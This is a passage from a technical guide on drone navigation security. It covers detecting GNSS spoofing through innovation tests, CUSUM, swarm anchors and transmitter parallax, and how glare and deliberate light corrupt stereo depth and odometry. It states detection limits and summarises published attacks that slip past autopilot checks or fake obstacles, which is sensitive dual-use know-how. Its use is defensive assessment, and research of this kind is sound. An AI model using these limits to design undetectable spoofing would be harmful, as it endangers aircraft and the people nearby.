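Many receivers cannot use the authenticated Galileo signal, and those that can would check it only once every 30 seconds. The drone's other sensors deliver readings many times a second, so software can compare them with GNSS throughout the flight. To set up the comparison, an engineer has to choose a reference, predict how far it will normally disagree with GNSS, set a threshold above that, and decide how long the disagreement must last before the alarm sounds.

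### The reference and its normal error

A check on GNSS needs a reference that works without GNSS. The state estimator's position is a poor choice because GNSS readings correct it throughout the flight. Visual-inertial odometry is better if it runs separately and takes in no GNSS data, but it can fail when glare blinds the cameras. A barometer can check height and a magnetometer can check heading, but neither gives a horizontal position.

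References also differ in how their errors behave. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) checks GNSS against Wi-Fi and mobile-network positions and against motion sensors. Network positions jump around more than GNSS positions, but their errors do not accumulate as those of motion sensors do. The method fits a smooth path to the network positions and the measured velocity and acceleration, estimates the path's uncertainty, and compares GNSS positions with the path. At a low false-alarm rate, it detected up to three times as many false positions as the methods it was compared with.

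The tests covered a simulated self-driving car and Android phones under real attacks, but no drones. A drone over open country may have no Wi-Fi or mobile network, which would leave it with only odometry.

### A worked example

Suppose GNSS positions scatter around the true position with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the odometry drifts by 1% of the distance flown. At 10 m/s, the standard deviation of the odometry error then grows by 0.1 m every second. If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. After t seconds, the normal disagreement between the two sensors has a standard deviation of

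σ(t) = √(2² + (0.1t)²)

The engineer sets the alarm at three standard deviations. If false signals move the reported position at a steady speed v, the offset after t seconds is v·t, and it reaches the threshold when v·t = 3σ(t). Solving for t gives

t = 6/√(v² − 0.3²)

| False drift | Time until the alarm | Offset by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3 s | 6.1 m |
| 1 m/s | 6.3 s | 6.3 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 15 s | 7.5 m |
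| 0.4 m/s | 23 s | 9.1 m |
| 0.35 m/s | 33 s | 12 m |
| 0.3 m/s or less | never | no limit |

An offset that grows at 0.3 m/s or less never exceeds the alarm threshold, which also grows to allow for odometry drift. After five minutes at 0.3 m/s, the reported position is wrong by 90 m and no alarm has sounded.

This lower limit on detectable drift is three standard deviations of the odometry error. With a standard deviation of 1% of flying speed, the limit is 0.3 m/s at 10 m/s and 0.15 m/s at 5 m/s. A drone with weak grounds for suspicion can therefore slow down to make the check more sensitive. Better odometry also lowers the limit. Averaging several GNSS readings does not, but it reduces the 2 m of noise, so the alarm catches fast drifts sooner.

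The calculation assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, that the odometry error grows in proportion to distance, and that the GNSS noise stays constant. In practice, reflections from a building can push GNSS positions to one side for many seconds, causing more false alarms than calculated. Odometry errors may also partly cancel out over a long flight, in which case the threshold could grow more slowly and the check would eventually catch even a slow drift. The times in the table are for the average disagreement, and noise can trigger the alarm somewhat earlier or later.

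Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, derived a similar limit for the worst case, in which the reference drifts in the same direction as the false position. The slowest false drift that their check can detect is

v* = 2γ/(1 − tₛ/T)

where γ is the speed at which the reference drifts, tₛ is the time when the spoofing starts, and T is the length of the flight. The factor of 2 arises because the threshold has to tolerate the reference's normal drift, and a reference that moves along with the false position then hides the same amount again. In simulations with spoofing that began a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit rose by 2.66 cm/s for every 1 cm/s of reference drift, against a predicted 2.67. Sensor noise added about 1.3 cm/s. With the odometry from the worked example (γ = 0.1 m/s), the formula gives 0.27 m/s before noise.

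### The normalised innovation test

Autopilots usually make this comparison inside the state estimator, using the innovation y. A position has several coordinates, and the filter may be more certain of one than of another. The normalised innovation test combines them into a single number:

D = yᵀS⁻¹y

S, the covariance matrix of the innovation, describes how large the innovations should normally be in each direction, given the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise of the sensor. If the errors in the coordinates are independent, D is the sum of the squares of the innovations after each is divided by its standard deviation.

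For example, a GNSS reading might differ from the prediction by 4 m to the east and 3 m to the north, with a standard deviation of 2 m in each direction. Then D = 2² + 1.5² = 6.25. If the filter's assumptions are correct, D follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each coordinate. For normal readings, D exceeds 5.99 in 5% of cases and 9.21 in 1%. This reading would pass the 1% test but fail the 5% test, even though neither coordinate is off by more than two standard deviations.

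With five readings a second, a 5% limit flags a good reading every 4 seconds on average, and a 1% limit every 20 seconds. This is acceptable if the filter only skips the flagged reading, because the IMU can bridge a fraction of a second, but it is far too frequent for an alarm that makes the drone land.

The result also depends on S, which comes from the noise levels the designer entered. If a designer doubles the assumed standard deviation to 4 m to stop nuisance rejections, D for the same reading falls from 6.25 to 1.56. An assessor should therefore ask for the assumed noise as well as the limit, because a high noise setting can let large disagreements pass even a strict limit.

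The engineer also has to decide how long a reading must exceed the limit before raising an alarm. Park and Yoo required three suspicious readings in a row, or 0.3 s at their rate of ten readings a second. They set each threshold using 120 simulated flights without spoofing, so that 5% of such flights would raise an alarm. Since each flight lasted 80 seconds, that is roughly one false alarm per 27 minutes of flying. They were comparing detectors, and a drone in service would need a much lower rate. Demonstrating a rate such as one false alarm per hundred hours would also take more data, since the 120 flights total less than three hours.

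### Adding up small errors

A slow drift can produce innovations that are each small enough to pass. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, looks for errors that keep pointing the same way. After each reading it updates a running total:

g = max(0, g_previous + s − k)

Here s is the signed innovation divided by its standard deviation, and k is an allowance for normal noise. The alarm sounds when g exceeds a limit h. A second total does the same for errors in the opposite direction.

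Suppose k is 0.5, h is 5, and a false signal shifts every innovation by one standard deviation. The total grows by an average of 0.5 per reading and reaches the limit after about ten readings, or about 2 seconds at five readings a second. A gate at three standard deviations would reject only about one reading in 44, or one about every 9 seconds, and these rejections would look like isolated outliers.

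The allowance k limits what the test can detect, because an error smaller than k does not accumulate on average. The test also assumes that normal errors change direction often. If reflections near a building shift the measured position to one side for half a minute, the total grows just as it does under spoofing.

Park and Yoo illustrate the advantage of memory. When the reference drifted in the same direction as the false position and about half as fast, a detector that judged each reading separately went from catching every attack to catching none. Cumulative tests still caught the change when the spoofing began, but these tests cannot separate two drifts that begin together and have the same shape.

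Other tests for slow trends use a moving average that gives recent readings more weight. In *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection*, Chen, Zhou and Xue (2026) report that one such test cut the delay in detecting drift on a quadrotor from 119 steps to 39.

These tests all become weaker if the reference follows the false signal. When a Kalman filter accepts the first slightly false readings, it adjusts its velocity estimate toward the false movement. Its next predictions then agree better with the next false readings, so the innovations shrink while the position error keeps growing. A safer test compares GNSS with odometry that receives no GNSS data.

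### What the gates in PX4 and ArduPilot let through

The gates in the two main open-source autopilots catch sudden errors better than slow ones. As described earlier, Jung and colleagues moved PX4's simulated position at 1 m/s without exceeding its innovation limit. Park and Yoo found the same weakness in ArduPilot. They ran its state estimator and flight controller on eight simulated drones and moved all the GNSS positions at 20 cm/s. The drones ended up about 10 m off course, and the built-in checks raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

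In a separate test with one drone, the gate did react when the false signal was removed abruptly. By then the filter's own estimate was wrong, so the alarm came when the GNSS position became correct again. Software that responds by trusting the estimate and rejecting GNSS would keep the false position and discard the correct one. A jump shows that one of the two positions is false, but the software needs a third source to tell which.

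ArduPilot's data contained evidence of the slow drift. When the researchers smoothed the recorded innovations after the flights and looked for a peak, they found the drift in all 20 attack runs at each speed from 2 to 20 cm/s, but in only one run out of ten at 0.5 cm/s. The same analysis raised a false alarm in one of ten normal runs, too small a sample to estimate the false-alarm rate.

Both autopilots let the user change the width of the gate, so an assessor should read the value from the aircraft. Narrowing the gate helps only up to a point, because a slow enough drift will still pass. An assessor learns more from simulating a flight with a slow false drift than from the setting alone.

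### False positions that pass the test and still cause collisions

*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) studied how much damage false positions can do when the estimator's tests don't detect them.

The simulated quadrotor uses a Kalman filter to estimate its position and velocity from an IMU and GNSS. A policy trained by reinforcement learning receives the displacements to the nearest moving obstacle and to the goal, and the velocities of that obstacle and the drone, each as three numbers. It outputs a velocity, which a conventional controller carries out. The policy was first trained to imitate a conventional avoidance program and then trained for 6,000 simulated flights. Without spoofing, it completed about 98% of missions.

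The simulation contains no camera, so any error in the estimated position goes directly into the clearance, as it does with stored obstacles.

A small false offset δ in the GNSS position changes the policy's command by approximately

Δa = J·G·K·δ

K is the share of the innovation that the filter applies to its estimate, G converts the change in the estimate into a change in the policy's inputs, and J describes how strongly the command responds to those inputs. Panda proved that if the resulting change in the command affects the expected reward at all, some offset small enough to pass the test will reduce the reward. The proof covers only very small offsets and does not quantify the harm.

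To find out how much harm false positions could do, Panda used an optimisation program to search for patterns of them. The program tested each candidate in repeated simulated flights and favoured patterns that greatly reduced the reward but rarely exceeded the innovation limit. Panda derived that limit from bounds on the sensor errors instead of the usual chi-squared table. It then tested two of the resulting patterns on detectors that the search had not used, including a chi-squared test and a CUSUM.

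| False positions | Missions completed | AUROC of the innovation tests | Flights flagged by recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 98% | | |
| Sinusoidal | about 59% | close to 1.0 | nearly all |
| Simple added offset | about 45% | low | 30–40% |
| Found by the search | 28–29% | 0.50–0.56 | 10–15% |

The patterns from the search raised the median collision rate from about 2% to 70–72%. Four innovation tests detected them little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56. The CUSUM did no better than the other three. This fits the weakness described above, because all four tests used the same innovations, which looked normal. The recurrent networks in the last column are neural networks trained on sequences of normal flight data, and they examined the estimated path instead of the innovations.

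The simple offset took no search to find and was hard to detect, but it cut mission success by more than half. The sinusoidal errors were much easier to detect and did less damage. A detector's score against obvious errors is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects the aircraft.

Checking the estimator alone doesn't account for how close the obstacle is or how sharply the policy reacts to an error, both of which determine whether the drone crashes. A half-metre offset that is harmless in open air is dangerous when the drone passes a metre from another aircraft, so the tolerance should depend on the clearance. An engineer can calculate the largest position error that would pass every check, then make the planner keep at least that much extra distance from any obstacle whose position comes from a map or a broadcast. In the worked example, a false drift of 0.5 m/s would require an extra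 7.5 m.

The study describes an unusually bad case. The search could test its patterns on the exact policy it was meant to mislead, as often as its computing budget allowed. Panda tested one policy on one simulated aircraft that had only GNSS and an IMU. Separate visual odometry might have caught offsets of several metres, though probably not much smaller ones. A camera that measured the obstacle directly would also have kept the false position from affecting the clearance.

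### Watching the policy's expectations

The drone may behave abnormally even when the innovations look normal. The 2025 detector by Panda and Guo, described earlier, looks for a change in the critic's estimates of future reward.

The detector keeps a probability for every possible age of the current pattern, meaning the number of steps since the estimates last changed their behaviour. With each new estimate q, it updates these probabilities:

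P(age = l + 1) ∝ P(age = l)·(1 − H)·p(q | l)

P(age = 0) ∝ Σ P(age = l)·H·p(q | l)

H is a fixed probability that the pattern changes at any given step. The term p(q | l) measures how well the average of the values since the last change, l steps ago, predicts the new value. After a lasting drop, averages that include values from before the drop are too high, so smaller values of l predict better and become more probable. The alarm sounds when the most probable l is at or below a set limit.

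This approach doesn't require choosing in advance how many readings to average. It outperformed several simpler methods, including the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM. But the drift used in the comparison was large. It began 100 seconds into the flight and pulled the reported position to a fixed point within 50 steps, and the missions failed.

The later study by Panda suggests that subtler errors are harder to find this way. Panda measured the critic's prediction error, the difference between the reward the critic expected and the one that followed. At single steps, the errors with and without spoofing overlapped considerably. Spoofed flights went worse than the critic predicted, but they stood out only when Panda averaged the errors over a whole flight, which is too late for an alarm to prevent a collision. Calculating the error also requires the true distance to the obstacle,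 which the drone may not have. The 2025 detector needs only the critic's estimates, which are available on board, but Panda did not try it on the patterns from the search.

### Detectors trained on real flight logs

Nearly all the results so far come from simulation, but researchers at East Texas A&M University used records of 96 real flights from a public dataset, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026), the university's account of the work, describes attacks with a single false location and others with false coordinates that changed over time.

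The detector uses no GPS data. It classifies short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal based on how fast the drone moves, in which direction and for how long. The researchers compared eight models and set aside 22 complete flights for testing. Setting aside whole flights matters because neighbouring stretches of one flight resemble each other, so a model can score well by recognising a flight from its training data.

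The best models had been trained on large collections of other data recorded over time. One of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% using only ten consecutive readings. The score combines the share of abnormal stretches the model detects with the share of its alerts that are correct.

More than half of the flights in the dataset were spoofed, but most drones will rarely encounter spoofing, so a much larger share of the alerts could be false in normal service.

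A detector without GPS data may also be limited because it presumably has to find traces of spoofing in how the aircraft moves, so the drone must already have reacted to the false position. An abrupt correction should be easy to recognise, but if the false position drifts gently, the drone's flight may look normal. The researchers analysed recorded flights and plan to run the detector during flight next.

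### Why a swarm can miss a shift that all its members share

Drones that fly in a group can check one another's positions. Each drone reports its GNSS position, and short-range radios measure the distances between the drones. If false signals affect only one drone, its reported position no longer fits those distances. Spoofing is also easy to notice when a single transmitter affects the whole group, because all the drones report nearly the same point.

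The check fails if false signals shift every reported position by the same amount. Suppose two drones are 5 m apart and both reported positions move 10 m east. The reported distance is still 5 m and so is the radio measurement. If z₁ and z₂ are the reported positions and b is the common shift, the shift disappears from the difference:

(z₁ + b) − (z₂ + b) = z₁ − z₂

Adding drones or measuring the distances more precisely does not help. In simulations that Park and Yoo published in August 2026, a distance check had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.56 (0.5 is chance) at drift speeds of 2 to 20 cm/s. A more elaborate check, which tested whether all positions and distances were consistent with one another, flagged one of 60 attacked runs.

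#### Giving some drones an independent position

The August paper proposes that some of the drones, called anchors, carry a source of absolute position that does not use GNSS, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known places. The median difference between the anchors' GNSS positions and their independent positions reveals the common shift. This check had an AUROC of 0.73 at a drift of 2 cm/s and 1.00 at 5 cm/s and above.

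Anchors can also restore the positions of drones that have no independent position source. The software works out the shape of the formation from the distances between drones, then fits that shape to the anchors' known positions to get the position of every other drone. One anchor is enough to detect a shift common to all the drones. Finding which way the formation is turned requires two, and ruling out its mirror image requires three that are not in a line.

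With four anchors among eight simulated drones, this method reduced a GNSS error of about 10 m to a median of 0.39 m for the drones without anchors. In a separate test, the error was still only 0.31 m when a quarter of the anchors reported false positions. It rose to 2.27 m when half did, because the software could no longer determine which group of anchors was correct.

Errors that several anchors share are more dangerous. In one series of simulations, a 10% rate of shared failures reduced detection from 100% to 17%. Cameras of the same type that look at the same landmarks could fail together in this way. The landmark camera was accurate to about 6 cm while the drone stayed within about 4 m of the correct place, but farther away the landmarks left its view and the error rose sharply. Computing time is also a constraint, since for 64 drones, restoring the positions took 139 ms on one processor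 core, too long for ten updates a second.

#### Noticing that the transmitters are too close

In November 2026 the same researchers proposed a check that needs no anchors. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, start from the fact that a real satellite is about 20,000 km away. By the time its signal reaches a swarm, the wavefront is practically flat. A signal from a transmitter a few kilometres away still has a noticeable curve, so it reaches drones at the edge of the formation slightly late. The extra distance is approximately

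q²/(2d)

where q is a drone's distance from the centre of the formation, measured across the direction of the signal, and d is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 m from the centre and a transmitter 5 km away, it is 20 cm. An attacker can delay the whole signal, but this adds the same amount for every drone and leaves the curve unchanged.

Twenty centimetres is less than the 30 cm of noise that the researchers assume for a single distance measurement, so the swarm has to combine many measurements. In the standard simulation, 16 drones each receive signals from eight satellites for ten seconds, which gives 1,280 distances at one reading a second. The software removes everything that clock errors and deliberate delays could explain, then tests whether the remainder resembles the pattern a nearby transmitter would produce. It also uses the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused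 by relative motion, which becomes informative when the formation turns and the drones move at different velocities.

The researchers simulated an attack that uses a separate transmitter for each satellite and keeps the formation's apparent shape. With the transmitters 5 km away, the test detected:

- 13% to 60% of ten-second periods in straight flight, depending on where the satellites were in the sky;
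- 47% to 86% during a turn of 5° per second with ordinary Doppler measurements;
- every period during the same turn with precise Doppler measurements.

A check based on distances between the drones detected at most 5%. The new test is set to raise a false alarm in no more than one of 512 periods, or about one every 85 minutes. A swarm that gets a weak warning in straight flight could make a turn to confirm it.

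The width of the formation matters most. In straight flight, a swarm 90 m wide detected at least half of the attacks only when the transmitters were closer than 3.4 to 5.6 km. For a swarm 300 m wide, that distance rose to between 42 and 65 km. A single drone cannot use the method.

These results come from simulations in which the noise is independent from one reading to the next. Real receivers have errors that last for several seconds, and a separate version of the test is designed for them. The drones also need receivers that output raw distance and Doppler measurements, and a data link to share them. The test can show that a transmitter is too close but not how far the swarm has moved, so the drones still need anchors or another independent reference to recover their true positions.

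## What sun glare and other strong light do to depth estimation

Visual-inertial odometry and stereo cameras can limit the harm from false satellite signals, but only while the camera images are usable. Strong light can spoil those images in several ways.

### How strong light changes the image

Strong light can saturate a camera's pixels, which mainly hides real obstacles. Each pixel can record light only up to a limit. On a scale from 0 to 255, every pixel that receives more than the maximum records 255, so the sky around the sun becomes a uniform white patch. A branch in front of that patch can disappear if light spreads from the bright area into its pixels. *Flare detection and avoidance in stereo vision systems* (2020), a US patent on drone cameras, describes obstacles that turn completely white and leave almost no contrast to track.

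The sun can also do harm from outside the picture. Light that enters the lens from the side scatters inside it and spreads a haze over the image, known as veiling flare. If the background has brightness B, the obstacle has brightness O, and the haze adds V to both, the contrast between them is

C = (B − O)/(B + O + 2V)

If the background has a brightness of 120 and the trunk 80, the contrast is 0.2 without haze. Haze that adds 100 to both halves the contrast to 0.1. If automatic exposure then halves the image's brightness to restore its usual level, the trunk differs from the background by 20 levels instead of 40. Wires and thin branches, which have little contrast to begin with, disappear first.

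Lens flare can also appear as separate bright spots, caused by light reflecting back and forth between the glass surfaces of the lens. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *DoubleStar* that a green spot remained even on cameras with anti-reflection coatings. The spot and the light source lay on opposite sides of the centre of the image, at equal distances from it.

Such a spot can hide a real obstacle or appear as a false one. If both cameras point in the same direction, the sun's spot falls in the same place in both images, and a shift of zero means a very distant object. Real cameras point in slightly different directions, and software rotates the images to compensate. This correction works for light from the scene, but it doubles the error for the spot, which moves in the opposite direction to the scene. If the cameras from the earlier examples (400 pixels focal length, 10 cm apart)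 differ by half a degree, the spot ends up about 7 pixels out of place. If the shift is in the direction that a near object would produce, the software calculates an obstacle 5.7 m away.

A smudge or water drop on the lens makes glare worse by scattering sunlight over the surrounding pixels, which hides whatever those pixels would have shown. Dirt can also create false obstacles. Martiros explains that it makes the two cameras record different brightness for the same object, so the software wrongly matches details between the two images.

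Automatic exposure lets in less light when the sky is bright, which darkens everything else. If the exposure drops to an eighth, bark whose brightness varied between 70 and 90 now varies between about 9 and 11. Stereo matching needs that texture, so a shaded trunk under a bright sky can disappear from the depth map. The darkening can also help by making a flare spot too faint to match. Zhou and colleagues think this is why false obstacles based on flare spots usually failed by day in their drone tests.

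### Why a stereo network still reports a distance

Stereo software takes a small area of the left image and compares it with the right image at every possible shift. One shift fits much better than the rest on bark or brick, but all of them fit equally well on a saturated white patch. Conventional software can leave such pixels empty, but a neural network usually outputs a number for every pixel.

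Many stereo networks, including the widely used PSMNet, assign a probability to each possible shift and output the average:

d = Σ k·p(k)

Here k is a shift in pixels, p(k) is its probability, and d is the shift that the software converts to a distance. Suppose that glare makes two shifts equally likely: 2 pixels, which fits the background at 20 m, and 8 pixels, which fits a branch at 5 m. The network outputs the average, 5 pixels, which converts to 8 m, although there is nothing at that distance. Unless the network also reports its uncertainty, the planner receives a single distance, just as it would for a clearly visible wall.

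Networks also fill gaps using what they have learned about how scenes usually look. *Generalization Evaluation of Deep Stereo Matching Methods for UAV-Based Forestry Applications* (2025) found that networks with strong single-image depth cues did best on surfaces without texture. One of them, BridgeDepth, was wrong by more than 3 pixels at only 0.39% of the pixels in a low-texture benchmark. This helps in front of a blank wall, but a white patch of glare looks much like open sky, so a network could place a branch hidden by the glare far away.

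Lens flare still causes errors in leading networks. *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (November 2026) shows an example in which flare caused errors in FoundationStereo's depth estimates. The paper's new method corrected them by making the depth calculated from the left camera's viewpoint agree with the depth from the right, but it lost some detail in the shrubs in the background. On road images, the method also sometimes smeared street lamps against the sky, which matters because thin poles against a bright sky are among the obstacles a drone most needs to detect. FoundationStereo already had this fault, and the new method seems to make it worse.

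Few published measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how glare affects drones' depth networks. *RobustSpring* (2025) tests stereo methods with changes in brightness, contrast, blur and noise. Such changes usually affect the whole image, whereas a flare spot affects one part of it and may differ between the cameras.

The closest figures come from an indoor ground robot. Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, tested it on polished floors, beside glass walls and on glossy tiles lit through a window. Its root-mean-square depth error rose from 2.2 cm without glare to 18.5 cm in mild glare and 84 cm in severe glare. The software added the wrong readings to a map, where they remained as false obstacles, and the robot completed only 28.6% of its runs in severe glare. These figures do not apply directly to an outdoor drone with a learned stereo network,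 because part of the error comes from reflections of the infrared pattern that the robot's depth camera projects to make matching easier.

### The same glare in visual-inertial odometry

Esfahani and Wang (2021) explain in *Robust Glare Detection* that glare creates false points for odometry software to track and blanks out parts of the image, which leaves too few real points to calculate movement.

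The false points are harmful because they do not move with the scene. When a drone turns right, trees move left in the image, but the flare spot opposite the sun moves right. A sunlit smudge on the lens stays in the same place in the image, as if the drone had not turned. Software can reject points that contradict the IMU, as Skydio's did for moving objects, but this works only while enough good points remain.

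*Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025) compared exposure-control methods by running the recorded images through ORB-SLAM2, a program that tracks camera movement without an IMU. In one group of recordings with a lot of sun glare, tracking failed on every route. In other recordings, failures often followed abrupt changes in exposure, because points in the new image no longer resembled those stored in the map.

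Programs that also use an IMU have similar trouble with changing light. According to *OTPL-VIO* (2026), methods that track points, such as ORB-SLAM3, often fail when the lighting changes, and tracking lines as well as points helps. *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments Under Sensor Degradation* (2026) says that with too few points and too many false matches, the software may lose track, corrupt its map or calculate a path that diverges from the true one. The same study notes that existing tests rarely establish how much disturbance causes a failure. An assessor therefore cannot simply look up how much glare a given odometry program tolerates.

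In *QueensCAMP* (2024), artificial overexposure had little effect on TartanVO, a learned odometry method, and sometimes improved its results. Dirt on the lens was much worse for ORB-SLAM2, which failed to track more than half the images in most recordings with a dirty lens. But artificial overexposure is a milder test than pointing a camera at the sun, which also adds flare spots and haze. TartanVO also outputs a motion estimate for every image, however poor, so it never reports that it has lost track.

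Software can reduce the damage by relying less on the cameras when the images are poor. *Adaptive Covariance and Quaternion-Focused Hybrid Error-State EKF/UKF for Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2025) compared measures of image quality on five recorded drone flights. The most consistent indicators of lighting were image entropy, which is low when most pixels have similar values, and the change in brightness between frames. When such a measure indicates poor lighting, the state estimator can briefly give more weight to the IMU.

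Glare also weakens the check on GNSS. In the earlier example, the drone flew at 10 m/s and its odometry drifted by 1% of the distance flown, so the check could not detect a false movement slower than 0.3 m/s. If glare raises the drift to 5% and the engineer widens the threshold to match, the check cannot detect a false movement slower than 1.5 m/s. If the threshold stays the same, the check raises false alarms whenever the drone flies towards the sun.

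### What manufacturers tell pilots

In the July edition of its X10 manual, Skydio (2026) still advises extreme caution when the sun is low because it can temporarily blind the cameras. Skydio adds that the drone "may be cautious or jerky when flying directly toward the sun". Pilots should clean all the cameras before each flight.

According to the X10 manual, vehicle headlights on the launch area at night can make the drone misjudge how dark its surroundings are. After take-off, it may suddenly switch to Attitude Mode, in which it stays level but no longer holds its position, so it can drift.

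According to DJI's manual for its Matrice 4 drones (DJI, 2025), the vision system cannot work properly near surfaces brighter than 40,000 lux or where the light changes often and drastically. DJI also advises pilots to be extra careful above 10,000 lux when using the function that steers around obstacles. Direct midday sun is around 100,000 lux, so ordinary fine weather can exceed both limits. The limits describe the brightness of the surroundings, so pilots cannot use them to work out how far from the sun the cameras must point.

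Strong sunlight is also known to trigger obstacle avoidance when nothing is in the way. In guidance for the Matrice 30, DJI warns that this can happen when the drone flies away from strong, direct sunlight, presumably because its rear cameras then face the sun. The company recommends switching avoidance off and flying home above all obstacles. DJI Thor, an administrator on the company's forum, suggested that a pilot could also disable avoidance when flying towards the sun. Disabling avoidance prevents unnecessary stops but removes the protection against real obstacles.

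When a drone stops while facing the sun, something other than glare may be the cause. In the DJI developer forum thread *MSDK V5.4.0 Mavic 3 Enterprise Obstacle Detection*, a user reported that drones kept interrupting their missions because of obstacles that were not there. The reply suggested flight towards a light source and dirt on the sensors as causes. But the user had already tried to disable obstacle sensing and still received the warnings, so a software fault is also possible. Images from the obstacle-avoidance cameras would help identify the cause in such cases, if the drone recorded them.

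### False and hidden obstacles created with deliberate light

Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker can use strong light to make a drone react to obstacles that do not exist. They tested two stereo cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense D415, and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. The light created false obstacles from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day. The drone's avoidance reacts to obstacles closer than 6 m, and the light could make false obstacles appear that close from up to 13 m away at night and 7 m by day.

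In flight, the drone stopped even though the pilot was commanding it to fly forward. In a mode that steers around obstacles automatically, it drifted off its path. The researchers also ran recorded images through three stereo networks. Direct light produced false obstacles in all three, and flare spots did so in two.

The test conditions favoured the attack. The "day" tests took place at 4,000 lux, well below the level at which DJI advises extra caution, and brighter surroundings could make the attack fail because the cameras then captured the background more clearly. The drone flew at 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground, and higher speed or altitude could also prevent the effect. Zhou and colleagues argued from simulation that a false distance could hide a real obstacle, but they did not show a real drone hitting one. The tests are good evidence of false stops and drifting on that model, but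 much weaker evidence of collisions or of how current drones would react.

Adding an infrared sensor to the stereo cameras did not remove the false obstacle in any test. The RealSense can project an infrared pattern and combine it with the normal images, but the strong light probably washed out the pattern. If so, this was a common-cause failure, since both sensors depend on light. Software could detect the attack by looking for saturated spots in the images or by checking the obstacle against radar.

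Guo and Tan (2025), in *Rolling in the Deep*, studied flickering light. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. Light that flickers quickly makes some rows brighter than others, so the image has stripes even when a person sees steady light. In a stereo pair, the stripes differ between the two images if the cameras are slightly misaligned or do not start at exactly the same time.

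In simulation, the stripes made parts of a surface appear up to tens of metres too far away, so a drone might try to fly through it. Mismatched stripes made parts of a surface 7 m away appear about 2 m away. When the cameras were perfectly aligned and synchronised, these false obstacles hardly occurred unless the light was tailored to the network. Good alignment and timing should therefore help against false obstacles, but the simulations give no reason to expect them to help against real obstacles that appear too far away.

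Guo and Tan added the stripes to road images and tested only one network, PSMNet. The cameras that took those images were 54 cm apart, about five times the spacing in the earlier drone examples. They did not test a real stereo camera under flickering light, a drone in flight or a defence. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would remove the stripes, but the brightness of the whole image could still vary from frame to frame. According to Martiros, Skydio chose rolling-shutter cameras for the Skydio 2 because they were lighter and cheaper and gave better images. Its software modelled the row-by-row exposure and synchronised the cameras precisely, but this was to handle fast movement, not flickering light.

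### Reducing glare and its effects

A lens hood reduces haze and flare spots by blocking light from the side, but it cannot help when the sun is in the picture, and it may cover part of the view. The Skydio 2's navigation cameras each covered 200°, so any hood deep enough to be useful would have appeared in the image. The flare patent describes hoods and visors that move into place when needed, which adds weight and moving parts. Polarising filters are lighter, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues they removed glare from sunshine, but not flare spots or light aimed straight into the lens.

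Exposure control has to balance the bright and dark parts of a scene, and do it quickly. *Efficient Camera Exposure Control for Visual Odometry via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a camera's built-in control could not keep up when the movement was twice as fast, and the overexposed images made odometry lose track. In a separate test with sudden changes of light, only one version of a learned controller coped with the most drastic change from dark to bright. It tended to choose short exposures, which left a margin before saturation. On a drone, short exposures also mean less detail in the shade, where an obstacle may be.

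#### Detecting glare and masking it

The patent's drone compares the distribution of bright and dark pixels in the images from its two cameras. If one is much brighter, the difference indicates where the light is coming from. This takes little computing power, but the patent only describes a design and gives no error rates.

Finding the exact area of glare is harder. Esfahani and Wang trained a network on 200 labelled images from the internet, relying on glare usually being bright, pale and low in contrast. The best version found 76% of the glare area on average, but only 45% of the area it marked was glare. Software that ignored everything marked would discard a lot of useful image. A detector trained for one specific drone camera might do better, since how glare looks depends on the camera and its exposure.

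Software can also use the time and the drone's position and heading to calculate where the sun should be. Small GNSS errors hardly matter, because a position error of 10 km changes the sun's direction by less than 0.1°, but heading errors matter much more. The calculation cannot predict reflections from water or windows.

In 2020, Skydio's drones detected dirty lenses by checking for disagreement between cameras. Martiros describes software that looked for regions where the images kept failing to match as the drone turned and the background changed. Such a region was probably dirty, so the software masked it and ignored its data. The drone kept flying but warned the pilot to land and clean the lens, or to land quickly if the mask covered much of a camera's view. This method suits dirt because dirt stays in the same place in the image. A flare spot moves as the drone turns, so it may be gone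 before the software has collected enough evidence.

Tsai's robot judges each depth reading separately. A small network estimates its reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the map ignores readings below 0.3. During training, the target for each valid reading is

R = exp(−|D − D*|/σ)

where D is the measured depth, D* is a reference depth and σ is the normal error at that distance. The reference comes from several viewpoints. Real objects stay in place as the robot moves, whereas false ones caused by reflections shift. In severe glare, the filter reduced the typical error of the accepted readings from 84 cm to 8.2 cm and raised the share of completed runs from 28.6% to 91.4%.

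The main map measures in that study count false obstacles and correctly identified free space, but not real obstacles that the filter removed. Those removals also matter for a drone, because it could hit an obstacle whose readings were discarded. The planner should treat any area with discarded readings as unknown, and either route the drone around it or keep the speed low enough to stop in time.

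#### Slowing down, turning or adding cameras

Suppose glare prevents the cameras from reliably detecting a branch more than 5 m away. With the 0.15 s latency and 6 m/s² braking from the earlier example, a drone flying at 12 m/s would have to slow to 6.9 m/s to be able to stop in time. The flare patent also proposes slowing down or stopping when glare interrupts the tracking of an obstacle.

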